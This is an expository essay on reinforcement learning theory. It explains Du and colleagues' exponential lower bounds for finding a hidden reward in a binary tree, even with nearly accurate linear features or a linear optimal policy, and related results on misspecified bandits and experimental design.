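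Good features let the learner draw conclusions about leaves it has never visited, but the earlier bounds did not establish whether this would be enough to avoid the search. Du and colleagues tested this by adding features to the same tree.

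## Is this a difficulty of exploration or of learning the reward?

Jin and colleagues describe exploration as "learning to visit states in order to investigate whether they hold high reward". This involves learning how to reach states and choosing which of the reachable states to test. When the transitions are known, only the second task remains, and in the 21-level tree it takes 943,718 trials. Du and colleagues deny that exploration in the standard sense causes the hardness, but they mean only the first task.

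Bandit theorists could fairly object that exploration doesn't require anything to be reached, since they speak of exploration in bandits, where the learner can pull any arm at any time. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies a learner that tests arms for a number of rounds and then recommends one. The learner is judged by its simple regret, which is how far the recommended arm falls short of the best one. If each leaf is an arm, this is exactly the tree problem, with a simple regret of 0 for the right leaf and 1 for any other, so in this sense the tree problem consists entirely of exploration.

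The disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides can accept the number of trials and the proof that knowing the transition model doesn't reduce it. But calling the problem exploration may suggest the wrong remedy. Many exploration methods steer the learner towards states it has rarely visited, which in the chain of twenty states reduces the number of episodes from half a million to 40 or fewer. In the tree, such a method can at most stop the learner from testing a leaf twice. A learner that picks leaves at random and forgets which ones it has tried needs about 2.4 million trials to find the reward with probability 0.9, and perfect exploration would make the search only about 2.6 times faster.

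### A bandit whose arms are paths

With a fixed start state and known deterministic transitions, the learner can work out before the first episode where every sequence of actions leads. It only has to choose among paths whose rewards it doesn't know, so the problem is a bandit with one arm for each path.

The four-leaf tree has eight deterministic policies, because three states each offer two actions. It has only four paths, because a policy that goes to s2 never uses its choice in s1. To calculate what a path pays, list the six state-action pairs from s0, a1 to s2, a2, and write 1 for each pair on the path and 0 for the others. The path to s5 is then

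φ = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0).

If θ is the list of the six rewards in the same order, the path's total reward is

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + ... + θ₆φ₆.

With the reward at s5, θ is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the total is 1. The learner knows φ for every path but doesn't know θ.

Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, use this description for any set of MDPs with the same transitions. They point out that a deterministic MDP is equivalent to a combinatorial semi-bandit, a problem in which the learner picks a set of items, here the steps of a path, and sees a separate reward for each one. *Combinatorial Multivariant Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications to Episodic Reinforcement Learning and Beyond* (2024) instead follows the more common convention of known rewards and unknown transitions, and treats each unknown transition distribution as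 an arm. Under that convention, the learner in the tree would have nothing to find out.

Seeing the reward for each step separately helps when paths share steps. Suppose a task has twenty choices between two actions, but the state records only the previous choice. There are still 1,048,576 paths, but only 78 state-action pairs: two at the first step and four at each of the other nineteen. Four well-chosen episodes cover all 78 pairs. If the rewards have no noise and the learner sees each one, it can then calculate the total reward of every path.

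The learner has less information if it sees only the total, and *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) calls this setting "significantly harder" than the one with separate rewards. But the total is still a sum of step rewards, so paths that share steps have related totals. In the example, the totals from 40 suitable episodes are enough to calculate the totals of all the other paths. The same structure appears in the online shortest-path problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses a route through a known graph and sees only the route's total loss. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* extends an algorithm for that problem to MDPs with known transitions.

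A single final reward that depends on the whole sequence of choices needn't be a sum, so the learner faces 1,048,576 unrelated numbers, one for each sequence. The same is true of the tree, even if the learner sees every step's reward, because the early steps that paths share all have a reward of 0 and each last step belongs to only one path.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, show more generally that the number of different paths matters more than whether the learner knows the transitions. Their learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class. They define the class's spanning capacity, C, as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of any deterministic MDP. For noisy rewards and a failure probability p, they prove that a learner needs at least on the order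 of

C ln(1/p) / epsilon²

trajectories, even if it knows the transitions. If the transitions are deterministic but unknown, on the order of

HC ln(N/p) / epsilon²

trajectories are enough, where N is the number of policies in the class.

For example, about a million policies for the 21-level tree take a2 in exactly one state and a1 everywhere else. Together they reach only 21 leaves, because a path can leave the all-a1 route at any of twenty steps or not at all. A learner that only has to match the best of these policies therefore has 21 leaves to test, compared with 1,048,576 if it has to match the best of all policies.

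So far every episode has started in the same state. If the environment picks the start state at random and shows it to the learner, the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (here, the start state) before it chooses an arm. Suppose each episode starts at the top of one of 1,000 trees, each with its own hidden reward. The learner has to search every tree separately if the trees have nothing in common, but one search is enough if the same sequence of twenty actions is correct in all of them.

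Random starts can also bring back the difficulty of reaching states. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which each episode starts in one of 2^(2H) combination locks (about a trillion when H = 20). To open a lock, the learner has to return to it many times, but in ordinary interaction it will almost never see the same lock twice. A learner with a simulator can return to any lock. In the binary tree, by contrast, an ordinary learner can return to any leaf by repeating its actions.

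### Where a prediction has to be accurate

Du and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call distribution mismatch. In supervised learning, a program learns to predict from examples, and its test cases come from the same distribution. A reinforcement learner has to predict rewards, but the distribution of states on which its predictions need to be accurate is unknown.

Predicting a reward of 0 at every leaf of the 21-level tree is wrong at only one of the 1,048,576 leaves, where it is off by 1. If all leaves are equally likely, the mean squared error is 1/1,048,576, which is excellent by the usual standards of supervised learning. But the prediction gives the learner no reason to prefer any action to another, and a policy that breaks ties at random finds the reward less than once in a million episodes on average. The best policy always ends at the rewarded leaf, where the prediction's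 squared error is 1.

With a fixed distribution of leaves, learning would be easy. Suppose the learner draws 100 leaves from some distribution, remembers the rewarded leaf if it comes up, and otherwise predicts 0 everywhere. If the rewarded leaf has probability q, the learner's expected squared error on that distribution is

q(1 - q)^100,

which is never more than 0.004. If q is large, the learner will probably see the reward, and if q is small, missing it hardly matters. This is true for any number of leaves, so the exponential difficulty doesn't come from an inability to do supervised learning.

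Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a mismatch of this kind in methods that improve a policy step by step. They use the advantage of an action, which is how much the learner gains by taking it once and then following its current policy, rather than following that policy throughout. For an episode of fixed length, their result implies that a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals the sum of the advantages of the best policy's actions, averaged over the paths the best policy takes.

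In the four-leaf tree with the reward at s5, the coin-flipping policy has a value of 1/4 from s0 and 1/2 from s2. Taking a2 in s0 therefore has an advantage of 1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4, and taking a1 in s2 has an advantage of 1 - 1/2 = 1/2. These add up to 3/4, which is exactly the policy's shortfall from the optimal value of 1. But a learner that flips coins reaches s2 only half the time. If it weights the best advantage in each state by how often it visits that state, the total is only 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2. With 21 levels, the shortfall is almost 1 but the weighted total is only about 0.00002, so the policy looks almost impossible to improve when judged by the learner's own experience.

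Kakade and Langford describe a similar problem with policy gradient methods, which change a policy in the direction of an estimated gradient. If the learner never reaches the reward, this estimate is zero. When the true gradient is tiny, zero is an accurate estimate of its size but gives no information about its direction.

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, compares the states a good policy visits to the test set in supervised learning, and notes that the learner may not know their distribution. The learner could try to be accurate everywhere, or sample from every possible test distribution, but the number of samples the second approach needs grows exponentially with the horizon.

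Knowing the transition model does not solve this problem. The learner can calculate how often any given policy will reach each leaf, but every leaf is the destination of some policy, and any of those policies could be the best one. No single distribution covers all the leaves well, because the probabilities add up to 1, so some leaf always has probability 1/1,048,576 or less.

### What if the learner knew more?

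Another way to look for the source of the difficulty is to give the learner more information. If it is told the whole reward function, it can find the best path by dynamic programming without any trials, although the calculation may be very large if the rewards are specified by a program instead of a table.

An almost correct reward function may be useless. For example, the guess that every step has reward 0 is correct for all but one of the tree's 2,097,150 steps, but it doesn't help the learner find that one. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows more generally that a model that is wrong about a single state-action pair can be useless if the learner doesn't know which pair it is.

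The learner could instead find out which states the best policy visits. In the tree, the best policy visits only one path, so the learner can follow it without seeing a reward. Expert demonstrations would serve the same purpose. A rough hint, such as a list of 1,000 leaves that includes the right one, also helps.

Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, uses a hint of this kind. It starts from states drawn from a user-supplied distribution and changes the policy a little at a time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, it stops after at most 7,200 rounds, however many states there are. But its guarantee on the quality of the final policy depends on how well this distribution covers the states the best policy visits. If the user can only supply a uniform distribution over a million leaves, the guarantee is useless.

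The unknown reward and the distribution mismatch are compatible explanations, because knowing where the reward is in this tree is the same as knowing where the best policy goes. The mismatch explanation is more useful once the learner has features, since it explains how predictions can be accurate almost everywhere and still not lead to the reward.

Knowing that the reward is smooth can help a great deal. Suppose the leaves are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 from left to right, and the rewards of any two leaves differ by at most ten times the distance between them. If the best leaf has a reward of 1, twelve evenly spaced trials are enough to find a reward above 1/2, because at least one tested leaf is within 1/22 of the best leaf and so has a reward of at least 1 - 10/22. In the original tree, the reward jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring leaves, so the factor is about a million instead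 of ten, and smoothness doesn't help. Kakade expects problems with very large sets of actions to need some smoothness assumption, as prediction problems with continuous outputs usually do. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated reading list, credits Kakade, Michael Kearns and John Langford with showing in 2003 that exploration is possible even with infinitely many states if there is a suitable measure of distance between them.

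Dense rewards, meaning rewards at many states instead of one, don't necessarily help. In another of Du and colleagues' constructions, every leaf has a positive reward. In the three-level version, the normal rewards at leaves s3 to s6 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, but one of these leaves has a reward of 1 instead. With 21 levels, the normal rewards range from 1/42 to 1/2. The learner knows the normal rewards in advance, so when it sees one at a leaf, it learns nothing about which other leaf has the reward of 1, and it still needs exponentially many trials.

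A single trial would be enough to find the best path if the learner instead received a reward of 1/20 for each choice that matched the best path's choice at that step. The learner could take any path and see which of its twenty choices were rewarded. Wherever a choice was not rewarded, the other action would be the right one.

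## Why do features that nearly predict value not help?

Features are supposed to let a learner predict rewards at leaves it has never visited. Du and colleagues constructed features that predict the value of every action in the 21-level tree to within 0.1, but a learner with these features still needs 943,718 trials.

### The theorem

Write φ(s, a) for the list of d features of action a in state s. The learner receives these features along with a guarantee. For every policy π and every level of the tree, there are d weights θ such that

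|Q^π(s, a) - θ·φ(s, a)| ≤ delta

for every state s at that level and every action a. Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and following π afterwards, and the dot product θ·φ(s, a) is the weighted sum of the features. The learner knows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't know what they are.

Theorists call this guarantee approximate policy completeness. It is stronger than a guarantee about Q* alone, because the best policy is only one of the policies it covers. Even under this guarantee, Du and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the lower bound quoted earlier, a constant times

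min{ S, 2^H, exp(d · delta² / 16) }

trajectories. With A actions instead of two, 2^H becomes A^H. Since linear functions are a special case of neural networks, the bound also covers learners that are promised only that some network predicts the values this well.

### Nearly orthogonal vectors

The construction depends on how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in a high-dimensional space. Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if their dot product is 0, and a space with d dimensions has room for at most d vectors that are all orthogonal to each other. If the dot products only have to be small, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with d. Du and colleagues show that n vectors of length 1, with all dot products between different vectors lying between -ε and ε, fit into 8 ln(n)/ε² dimensions (rounded up).

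The proof uses randomly chosen unit vectors. The dot product of two such vectors has the same distribution as the first coordinate of one of them, which is typically about 1/√d in size. The probability that its square exceeds β/d is at most exp(-β/4) when β is at least 6. Setting β = 8 ln(n) makes this probability at most 1/n² for each pair. There are n(n-1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair has too large a dot product is less than 1/2, and a suitable set of vectors must exist.

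Each state s_i in the tree gets one of these vectors, p_i, which has d/2 entries. The features of action a1 in s_i are p_i followed by d/2 zeros, and the features of a2 are d/2 zeros followed by p_i. The features do not depend on where the reward is.

For H = 21 and delta = 0.1, the vectors need 8 · 21 · ln(2)/0.01 dimensions, or 11,645 after rounding up. Doubling this for the two actions gives d = 23,290 features for 2,097,151 states. The proof shows only that random vectors work at least half the time, but at this size the chance of failure is less than one in a trillion.

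### Checking the error

At each level above the leaves, exactly one state-action pair lies on the path to the reward. Multiplying that pair's features by its value under a policy π gives the weights θ that predict π's values at that level.

In the four-leaf tree with the reward at s5, the pair at the second level is a1 in s2. Its optimal value is 1, so the weights for Q* are its features, p2 followed by zeros.

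| State | Action | Q* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 | 0 | p1·p2, between -delta and delta |
| s1 | a2 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | a1 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | a2 | 0 | 0 |

The same three cases cover every level of every tree in the family. If the action differs from the one on the rewarded path, its features are zero wherever the weights are non-zero, so the prediction is 0, which is correct. If the action is the same but the state is different, the true value is 0 and the prediction is a dot product of size at most delta. For the state-action pair on the path, the prediction is exact because the vector has length 1.

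For other policies, the predictions shrink in proportion to the action values. Under the coin-flipping policy, a2 in s0 has value 1/2, so the weights at the top level are half the features of that pair. No policy's action value is greater than 1, so the error never exceeds delta.

### What the learner can infer from a trial

The weights that make these predictions are the features of the rewarded path, so a learner could write them down only if it already knew the path. If it tries to estimate them from trials instead, each trial that returns 0 rules out only the leaf it tested. Suppose the learner tests a leaf of the 21-level tree and gets 0. For every other leaf that might hold the reward, the corresponding weights predict a value between -0.1 and 0.1 at the tested leaf, which is compatible with the observed 0.

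The number of trials is therefore the same as without features. The features don't depend on the hidden number, so the player in the guessing game behind the proof can supply them along with the transitions. All three terms in the theorem's formula come to about 2.1 million for this tree.

The permitted error of 0.1 is large enough to hide all the differences between the small dot products. If the reward for each last step exactly equaled its predicted value, such as 0.0137 instead of 0, one trial with each action would be enough to identify the best leaf, because random vectors almost never produce the same dot product twice.

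### Approximate rank

Du and colleagues describe the same construction as a matrix. It has one row for each possible position of the reward and one column for each leaf, and each entry is the reward that the leaf gives when the reward is in that position. This is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The rank of a matrix is the smallest d for which every entry is the dot product of d numbers belonging to its row and d numbers belonging to its column. Here, the row's numbers are the weights and the column's numbers are the features.

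An identity matrix with n rows has rank n. Features that predict the reward exactly, wherever it is, therefore need as many numbers as there are leaves. The ε-rank, which allows some error, is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries all lie within ε of the original ones. Alon, Lee and colleagues (2013) show in *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications* that the identity matrix's ε-rank is at most of order log(n)/ε² and at least of order log(n)/(ε² log(1/ε)).

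The lower limit comes from Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, and a simpler inequality in the same paper shows why there must be one. Take n unit vectors in d dimensions and make a matrix of all their dot products. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the squares of all the entries, which come to at most n + n(n-1)ε². Hence

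d ≥ n / (1 + (n-1)ε²).

For 1,048,576 vectors and ε = 0.1, at least 100 dimensions are necessary. The full theorem gives a stronger lower bound for large n, because the bound keeps growing with log(n). Random vectors therefore use close to the smallest possible number of features.

*New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) restates Alon's theorem as an upper limit of 2^(c · d · ε² · log(1/ε)) such vectors in d dimensions, where c is a constant. This limit is why the lower bound on trajectories needs its third term. If there are too few features for the whole tree, Du and colleagues use a shorter tree, and the bound shrinks. With delta = 0.1, the third term is about 518 for 10,000 features and less than 2 for 1,000 features.

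### Features that nearly describe the model

Du and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 gives the same lower bound when the features approximate the transitions and rewards directly. In this setting, each state s' has its own list ψ(s') of d numbers, and ψ(s')·φ(s, a) is within delta of the probability that action a in state s leads to s'. At each level, a weighted sum of the features is also within delta of the expected reward.

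The proof uses the same tree and features. Exactly one state-action pair leads to each state s' below the top, and ψ(s') is the feature list of that pair. The predicted probability is then 1 for the correct next state and at most delta in absolute value for any other. The reward weights are the features of the rewarded step at the last choice and 0 at earlier levels.

Du and colleagues concede that requiring only a small error in each entry "may be a weak condition" for a transition matrix. If an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability, a model that gives every state a probability of 0 is off by only 0.001 in each entry. In the 21-level tree, the linear model assigns non-zero "probabilities" to about 524,000 wrong leaves at the last step. They are typically around 0.007 in size, and some are negative. Their absolute values add up to about 3,900, while the true probabilities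 add up to 1.

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, would reveal this error. Du and colleagues note that polynomial algorithms exist when the total variation error is small. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, prove that the loss from such an error grows in proportion to it. But the loss also grows with the cube of the effective horizon, the number of steps over which discounted rewards matter, so for 20 steps the multiplier is at least 8,000. Their method also uses the reward function directly, which the learner in the tree doesn't have.

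*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) covers errors in both transitions and rewards. If both are within ζ of a linear model with d features, the learner's regret grows by about ζ · d · H per step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With an error of 0.001, 100 features and 20 steps per episode, regret grows by about 2 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms.

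Measuring error by total variation instead of entrywise would therefore exclude the tree's poor transition model but would not remove the difficulty with the reward. A small error in the rewards can make even a one-step problem exponentially hard, even though it has no transitions between choices to approximate.

### The same problem with a single choice

Two replies from 2019, one by Van Roy and Dong and the other by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*), reduce the problem to one step. Both add features to the needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which only one of k actions gives a reward. This makes it a misspecified linear bandit, meaning a bandit whose rewards are within a known error of a linear function of the features. For 1,048,576 actions, giving each action a random feature vector with only 11,091 entries is enough to keep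 that error within 0.1.

Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner that must always succeed needs (k+1)/2 queries on average, or about 524,000 here. This is smaller than 943,718 because it is an average, and a learner that stops when it finds the reward often finds it early. Van Roy and Dong put the number of trials at order 2^d. The lemma they use fits only exp(d · delta²/8) actions into d dimensions, which is fewer but still exponential in d for a fixed error.

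Both replies also show that the learner can find a reasonably good action with few queries if it accepts a loss of order delta · √d instead of delta. Van Roy and Dong's algorithm keeps track of all the weights that are still consistent with the observed rewards, and always tries the action whose predicted reward varies most among them. They bound the number of such trials using the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of points can be when the values at earlier points never determine the value at the next.

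### Choosing which actions to test

Lattimore and colleagues instead choose all their queries in advance, using a method from experimental design. The learner picks a set of actions and gives each a weight ρ(a), with the weights adding up to 1. It tries each action in the set once, fits a linear function to the rewards by weighted least squares, and recommends the action with the highest predicted reward.

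The quality of the predictions depends on which actions the learner tests. Write each action's feature list as a column vector a, and let G be the sum of ρ(a) · aaᵀ over the tested actions. For any action b, the number bᵀG⁻¹b measures how far the fit has to extrapolate to reach b. If the tested actions all have similar features, this number is huge for actions with different features. In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the best choice of actions and shares ρ brings the largest value of bᵀG⁻¹b down to exactly d, provided the feature vectors span all d dimensions. The feature vectors of the actions in this best set lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid, centred at the origin, that contains every feature vector.

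The best set may have as many as d(d+1)/2 actions. Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly worse one, which allows bᵀG⁻¹b to reach 2d but has at most 4d log log d + 16 actions. Each observed reward differs from the linear function by at most delta, so the fitted prediction for b is off by at most

delta · Σ ρ(a) |bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ delta · √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ delta · √(2d).

The first inequality holds because the average of absolute values never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares. The true reward of b can differ from the linear function by another delta. The learner may overestimate the recommended action's reward by this total and underestimate the best action's reward by the same amount, so it loses at most 2 · delta · (1 + √(2d)).

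Small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose an action's features are 100 numbers, each either +1 or -1, and there is an action for every combination. Every action that agrees with a particular action b in more than half of its features has a reward of 0.01, and every other action has a reward of -0.01. The linear function with zero weights is then off by only 0.01 on every action. But if the learner observes the reward of every action and fits a linear function by least squares, the fit predicts a reward of about 0.08 for b. The errors all push the fit in the same direction, and more data would not correct this.

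Supervised learning avoids this problem because its predictions need to be accurate only on average. Lattimore and colleagues point out that, with n examples from a fixed distribution, least squares has a mean squared error of order d/n + delta², where the delta² term is not multiplied by d.

### How much accuracy costs

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound that shows how quickly the number of queries changes with the permitted loss. If the learner may lose at most Δ, some feature map with enough actions requires at least

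(1/2) exp( (d-1)/8 · (delta/Δ)² )

queries. The following table uses d = 1,000 and delta = 0.01.

| Permitted loss | Queries |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | at least 18 trillion for some feature maps |
| 0.03 | at least 530,000 for some feature maps |
| 0.05 | at least 74 for some feature maps |
| 0.1 | at least 2 for some feature maps |
| 0.92 | at most about 7,750 for any feature map |

In the hard problem for the 0.03 row, one action has a reward of 0.03 and all the others have a reward of zero, so an error of 0.01 is a third of the largest possible loss. The results leave a wide gap between 0.1 and 0.92, but the loss grows with √d in both bounds.

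For the 21-level tree with 23,290 features and an error of 0.1, delta · √d is about 15. The full formula bounds the learner's loss at 43, although no policy can lose more than 1. To get this guarantee, the learner may have to test up to 215,000 leaves. If the reward is at a random leaf, testing that many will find it about one time in five. Otherwise the learner sees only zeros, and the fitted function predicts 0 everywhere.

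More accurate features do not change this, as long as they come from the same construction. The number of features d is proportional to 1/delta², so for a tree with 21 levels, delta · √d is always √(16 · 21 · ln 2), or about 15.3. An error of 0.2 takes 5,824 features and an error of 0.05 takes 93,160. An error of 0.01 takes 2,328,976, which is more than one for each state. At that point it would be simpler to give each of the million last steps its own feature, which would predict the rewards exactly. In deeper trees, small errors take far fewer features relative to the number of leaves. With 51 levels and about 10^15 leaves, an error of 0.01 takes only 5.7 million features.

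Van Roy and Dong compare the two results in terms of delta · √d. The needle-in-a-haystack problem is possible when delta · √d is at least √(8 ln k), which is about 10.5 for a million actions. When it is at most 1/100, their algorithm finds an action within 1/4 of the best using a number of trials roughly proportional to d. The lower and upper bounds are consistent because they apply to different combinations of error and dimension. Neither bound, as stated, covers the values in between, although the upper bound also holds for some of them, since Van Roy and Dong chose 1/100 for simplicity.

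### From one choice back to many

Lattimore and colleagues extended their method to reinforcement learning with a generative model, under the same policy completeness assumption as Du and colleagues. The learner picks a small set of state-action pairs by experimental design. It runs its current policy several times from each pair and averages the total rewards, then uses the features to estimate the value of every other pair. It switches to the policy that looks best under these estimates and repeats the process.

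The number of samples does not depend on the number of states or actions. The final policy's loss is at most a constant times delta · √d times the square of the effective horizon. If the effective horizon is 20, its square is 400, so delta · √d must be well below 1/400 for the guarantee to be useful. Du and colleagues accept that this result shows their lower bound has the right dependence on delta and d. How small the error must be in deterministic problems with known transitions is a separate question.

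The √d factor still appears in later work on bandits. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cites Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound on regret, of order delta · √d per round, as the reason to expect extra regret in misspecified problems. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lists upper bounds with the same term. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that once the permitted error passes a problem-dependent limit, the lower bound on samples is the same as if the learner had no features. That limit is at most the difference between the best and worst mean rewards.

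### Structure that reduces the error

Better algorithms cannot remove the √d for every set of features, but some kinds of features allow much smaller losses. Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" that sparsity would help. A linear function is s-sparse if only s of its d weights are non-zero. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that with such a function, a learner can get within a constant multiple of delta using on the order of (d/delta)^s queries. The algorithm considers every set of s features and every rounded set of weights. It then tries actions on which two candidates disagree by more than the permitted error, and each trial eliminates at least one of the two.

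This number of queries is polynomial in d when s is fixed, but it can still be large. With 1,000 features, two non-zero weights and an error of 0.1, it is on the order of 100 million. Dong and Yang also prove that the number must grow exponentially with s to keep the loss close to delta. Sparsity does not help in the tree, because the weights are a copy of a random vector and nearly all of its 11,645 entries are non-zero.

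Smoothness can also limit how much the error is multiplied. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies kernel methods, which in effect use infinitely many features and measure their complexity by an effective dimension. The general guarantee again multiplies the error by the square root of this dimension. For certain one-dimensional problems, whose features are waves that become less important as their frequency increases, the paper reduces the multiplier to a logarithm. For example, when the effective dimension is around 10,000, the multiplier may fall from about 100 to about 18, ignoring constants.

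Maran and Szepesvári attribute the improvement to localization, which keeps an error in one region from spreading to the whole function. The tree's random features lack this property, because the features of neighbouring leaves are no more related than those of any other two leaves.

### Are almost all feature maps bad?

Because random vectors work in the construction, Du and colleagues conclude that "almost all feature extractors induce a hard MDP instance". They take this as evidence that their result is not pathological and that the same problems may arise in practice.

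The mathematics is correct if "almost all" refers to features drawn at random, in enough dimensions, for the states of this tree. But the tree is already hard without features, and random features contain no information about where the reward is, so it is unsurprising that they don't help. Engineers use what they know about the task to design features or to train a neural network to produce them. We can't infer much about how often these features are bad from the probability that a random feature map is bad.

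The claim does not hold for every feature map. Lattimore and colleagues give what they call a "silly example", in which every feature of every action is 0. If the rewards are within delta of a linear function of these features, they are all within delta of 0. For delta below 1, this rules out a hidden reward of 1, so the learner can stop without any trials. The guarantee is therefore very informative even though the features are useless. With nearly orthogonal features, the guarantee allows a reward of 1 at any leaf, so it doesn't help the learner find the reward.

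Van Roy and Dong conclude that a small error is evidence that the features are informative only if the same number of uninformative features could not achieve it. Suppose the last layer of a neural network provides 4,096 features for the 21-level tree. With 4,096 random features, we can predict every value to within about 0.24, so an error of 0.24 is no evidence that the network has learned anything about the reward. For the corresponding problem with a single choice, Lattimore and colleagues' method guarantees an action within 1/2 of the best only if the error is below about 0.0027. If the error is between those two figures, we cannot tell from its size alone whether the features will help.

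## Why is knowing the form of the best policy not enough?

A learner can act well without predicting values, as long as it knows which action is better in each state. Features can be enough to identify that action exactly even when they predict values badly. Policy-based methods rely on this. They assume that a good policy has a certain form and search for the best policy of that form.

The simplest form is a linear policy, which gives each action a score, θ·φ(s, a), and takes the highest-scoring action. The weights θ may differ from level to level. Du and colleagues show that a learner may have to search the whole tree even if it knows that the best policy is exactly linear.

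### One feature

The first example has a single feature, which is +1 for a1 and -1 for a2 in every state. A positive weight at a level means taking a1 in every state on that level, and a negative weight means taking a2. If the reward in the four-leaf tree is at s5, the best policy has weight -1 at the top level and +1 at the second. This policy also takes a1 in s1, but that doesn't affect the reward because both actions there have value 0.

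Wherever the reward is, some choice of signs leads to it, so the best policy is always linear. The optimality gap is 1, the largest possible. But the feature depends only on the action, so it contains no information about the reward's position, and the guessing game from the original proof applies unchanged. Finding a 1/2-optimal policy with probability 0.9 still takes on the order of 2^H trajectories.

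The same feature is nearly useless for predicting values. At the second level, a1 is worth 1 in s2 and 0 in s1, but any weight gives the same prediction for both, so the error is at least 1/2 in one of them. Features that identify the best action therefore help the learner much less than features that predict Q* exactly, with which the algorithm of Wen and Van Roy would need only polynomially many trials.

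### Why a small logarithm doesn't help

With 21 levels, there are 1,048,576 linear policies, one for each sequence of twenty actions. As in the combination lock, the natural logarithm of that number is only about 14, so the class would be easy to search in supervised learning. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3,372 labelled examples are enough to choose among that many classifiers and, with probability 0.9, get one whose error rate is within 0.1 of the best.

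Supervised learning needs so few examples because the learner can use each correct label to test all million classifiers. In reinforcement learning, a reward tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. If the learner makes one random choice between two actions, each trial tests about half of the candidates. With twenty such choices, each trial tests one linear policy in 1,048,576.

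Jia and colleagues describe a classical method, importance sampling, in which both effects are visible. The learner takes random actions for a while. To estimate the value of a policy, it keeps the trajectories in which that policy would have acted the same way and scales up their rewards to make up for the trajectories it discards. To choose among N policies with A actions and H choices, this takes on the order of

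A^H ln(N) / epsilon²

trajectories. With a single choice, A^H is just A and the method is cheap. With twenty choices, the logarithm is still there, but a factor of about a million multiplies it.

### Rewards that point the wrong way

One objection to the one-feature example is that most of its states don't matter. Off the path to the reward, every action is worth 0, so a policy can do anything there and still be optimal. Du and colleagues address this with Theorem 4.3, their main result on policy-based learning. The theorem uses the graded rewards mentioned earlier, which give every state a single best action.

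The rewards at the leaves start at 1/2 for the path that always takes a1, and each a2 along the way lowers the reward by 1/(2H). One leaf then gets a reward of 1 instead. For H = 3, with s5 as the special leaf, this gives:

| Leaf | Path | Ordinary reward | Reward with s5 raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| s3 | a1, a1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| s4 | a1, a2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| s5 | a2, a1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| s6 | a2, a2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

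The best action is now a2 in s0 (1 against 1/2), a1 in s1 (1/2 against 1/3) and a1 in s2 (1 against 1/6). The smallest loss from a wrong choice is 1/6, in s1, so the optimality gap is 1/(2H). Wherever the special leaf is, the best policy takes a1 in every state, with at most one exception on each level.

Most leaves now look informative, because replacing an a2 with an a1 almost always improves the reward. But this trend leads to the leaf with reward 1/2 and has nothing to do with the special leaf. Suppose a learner in the 21-level tree takes a1 with probability q in every state. Under the ordinary rewards, its expected total is

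1/2 - 20(1 - q)/42,

which rises with q at a rate of about 0.48. Suppose also that the special leaf is the one at the end of twenty a2s. At q = 1/2, this leaf pulls q downwards at a rate of only about 0.00004, some 13,000 times weaker. Even a learner that could calculate the gradient exactly would move towards a1 and end up with a reward of 1/2. In the original tree the gradient was almost zero, whereas here it is large and points the wrong way.

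Improving a policy in small steps does work under some conditions. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study one called variational gradient dominance. Roughly, if a policy falls well short of the best in its class, a small change towards some other policy in the class must improve it at a rate proportional to the shortfall. They prove that when a class meets this condition and contains all mixtures of its policies, several step-by-step methods, including a variant of conservative policy iteration, need only polynomially many samples, regardless of the number of states. They also measured the condition in several standard test environments and found that its constants were of reasonable size.

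The graded tree badly violates the condition. The policy that always takes a1 has a value 1/2 below that of the best policy, but every small change to it lowers its value further, unless the path to the special leaf contains only one a2.

### A clear margin in every state

Theorem 4.3 also gives the learner a margin, meaning that in every state the best action's score exceeds the other action's by at least Δ. All feature and weight vectors have length 1. To arrange this, Du and colleagues need a linear function that singles out one exceptional state on a level, whichever state that is. In the 21-level tree, the widest level at which the learner chooses an action has 524,288 states.

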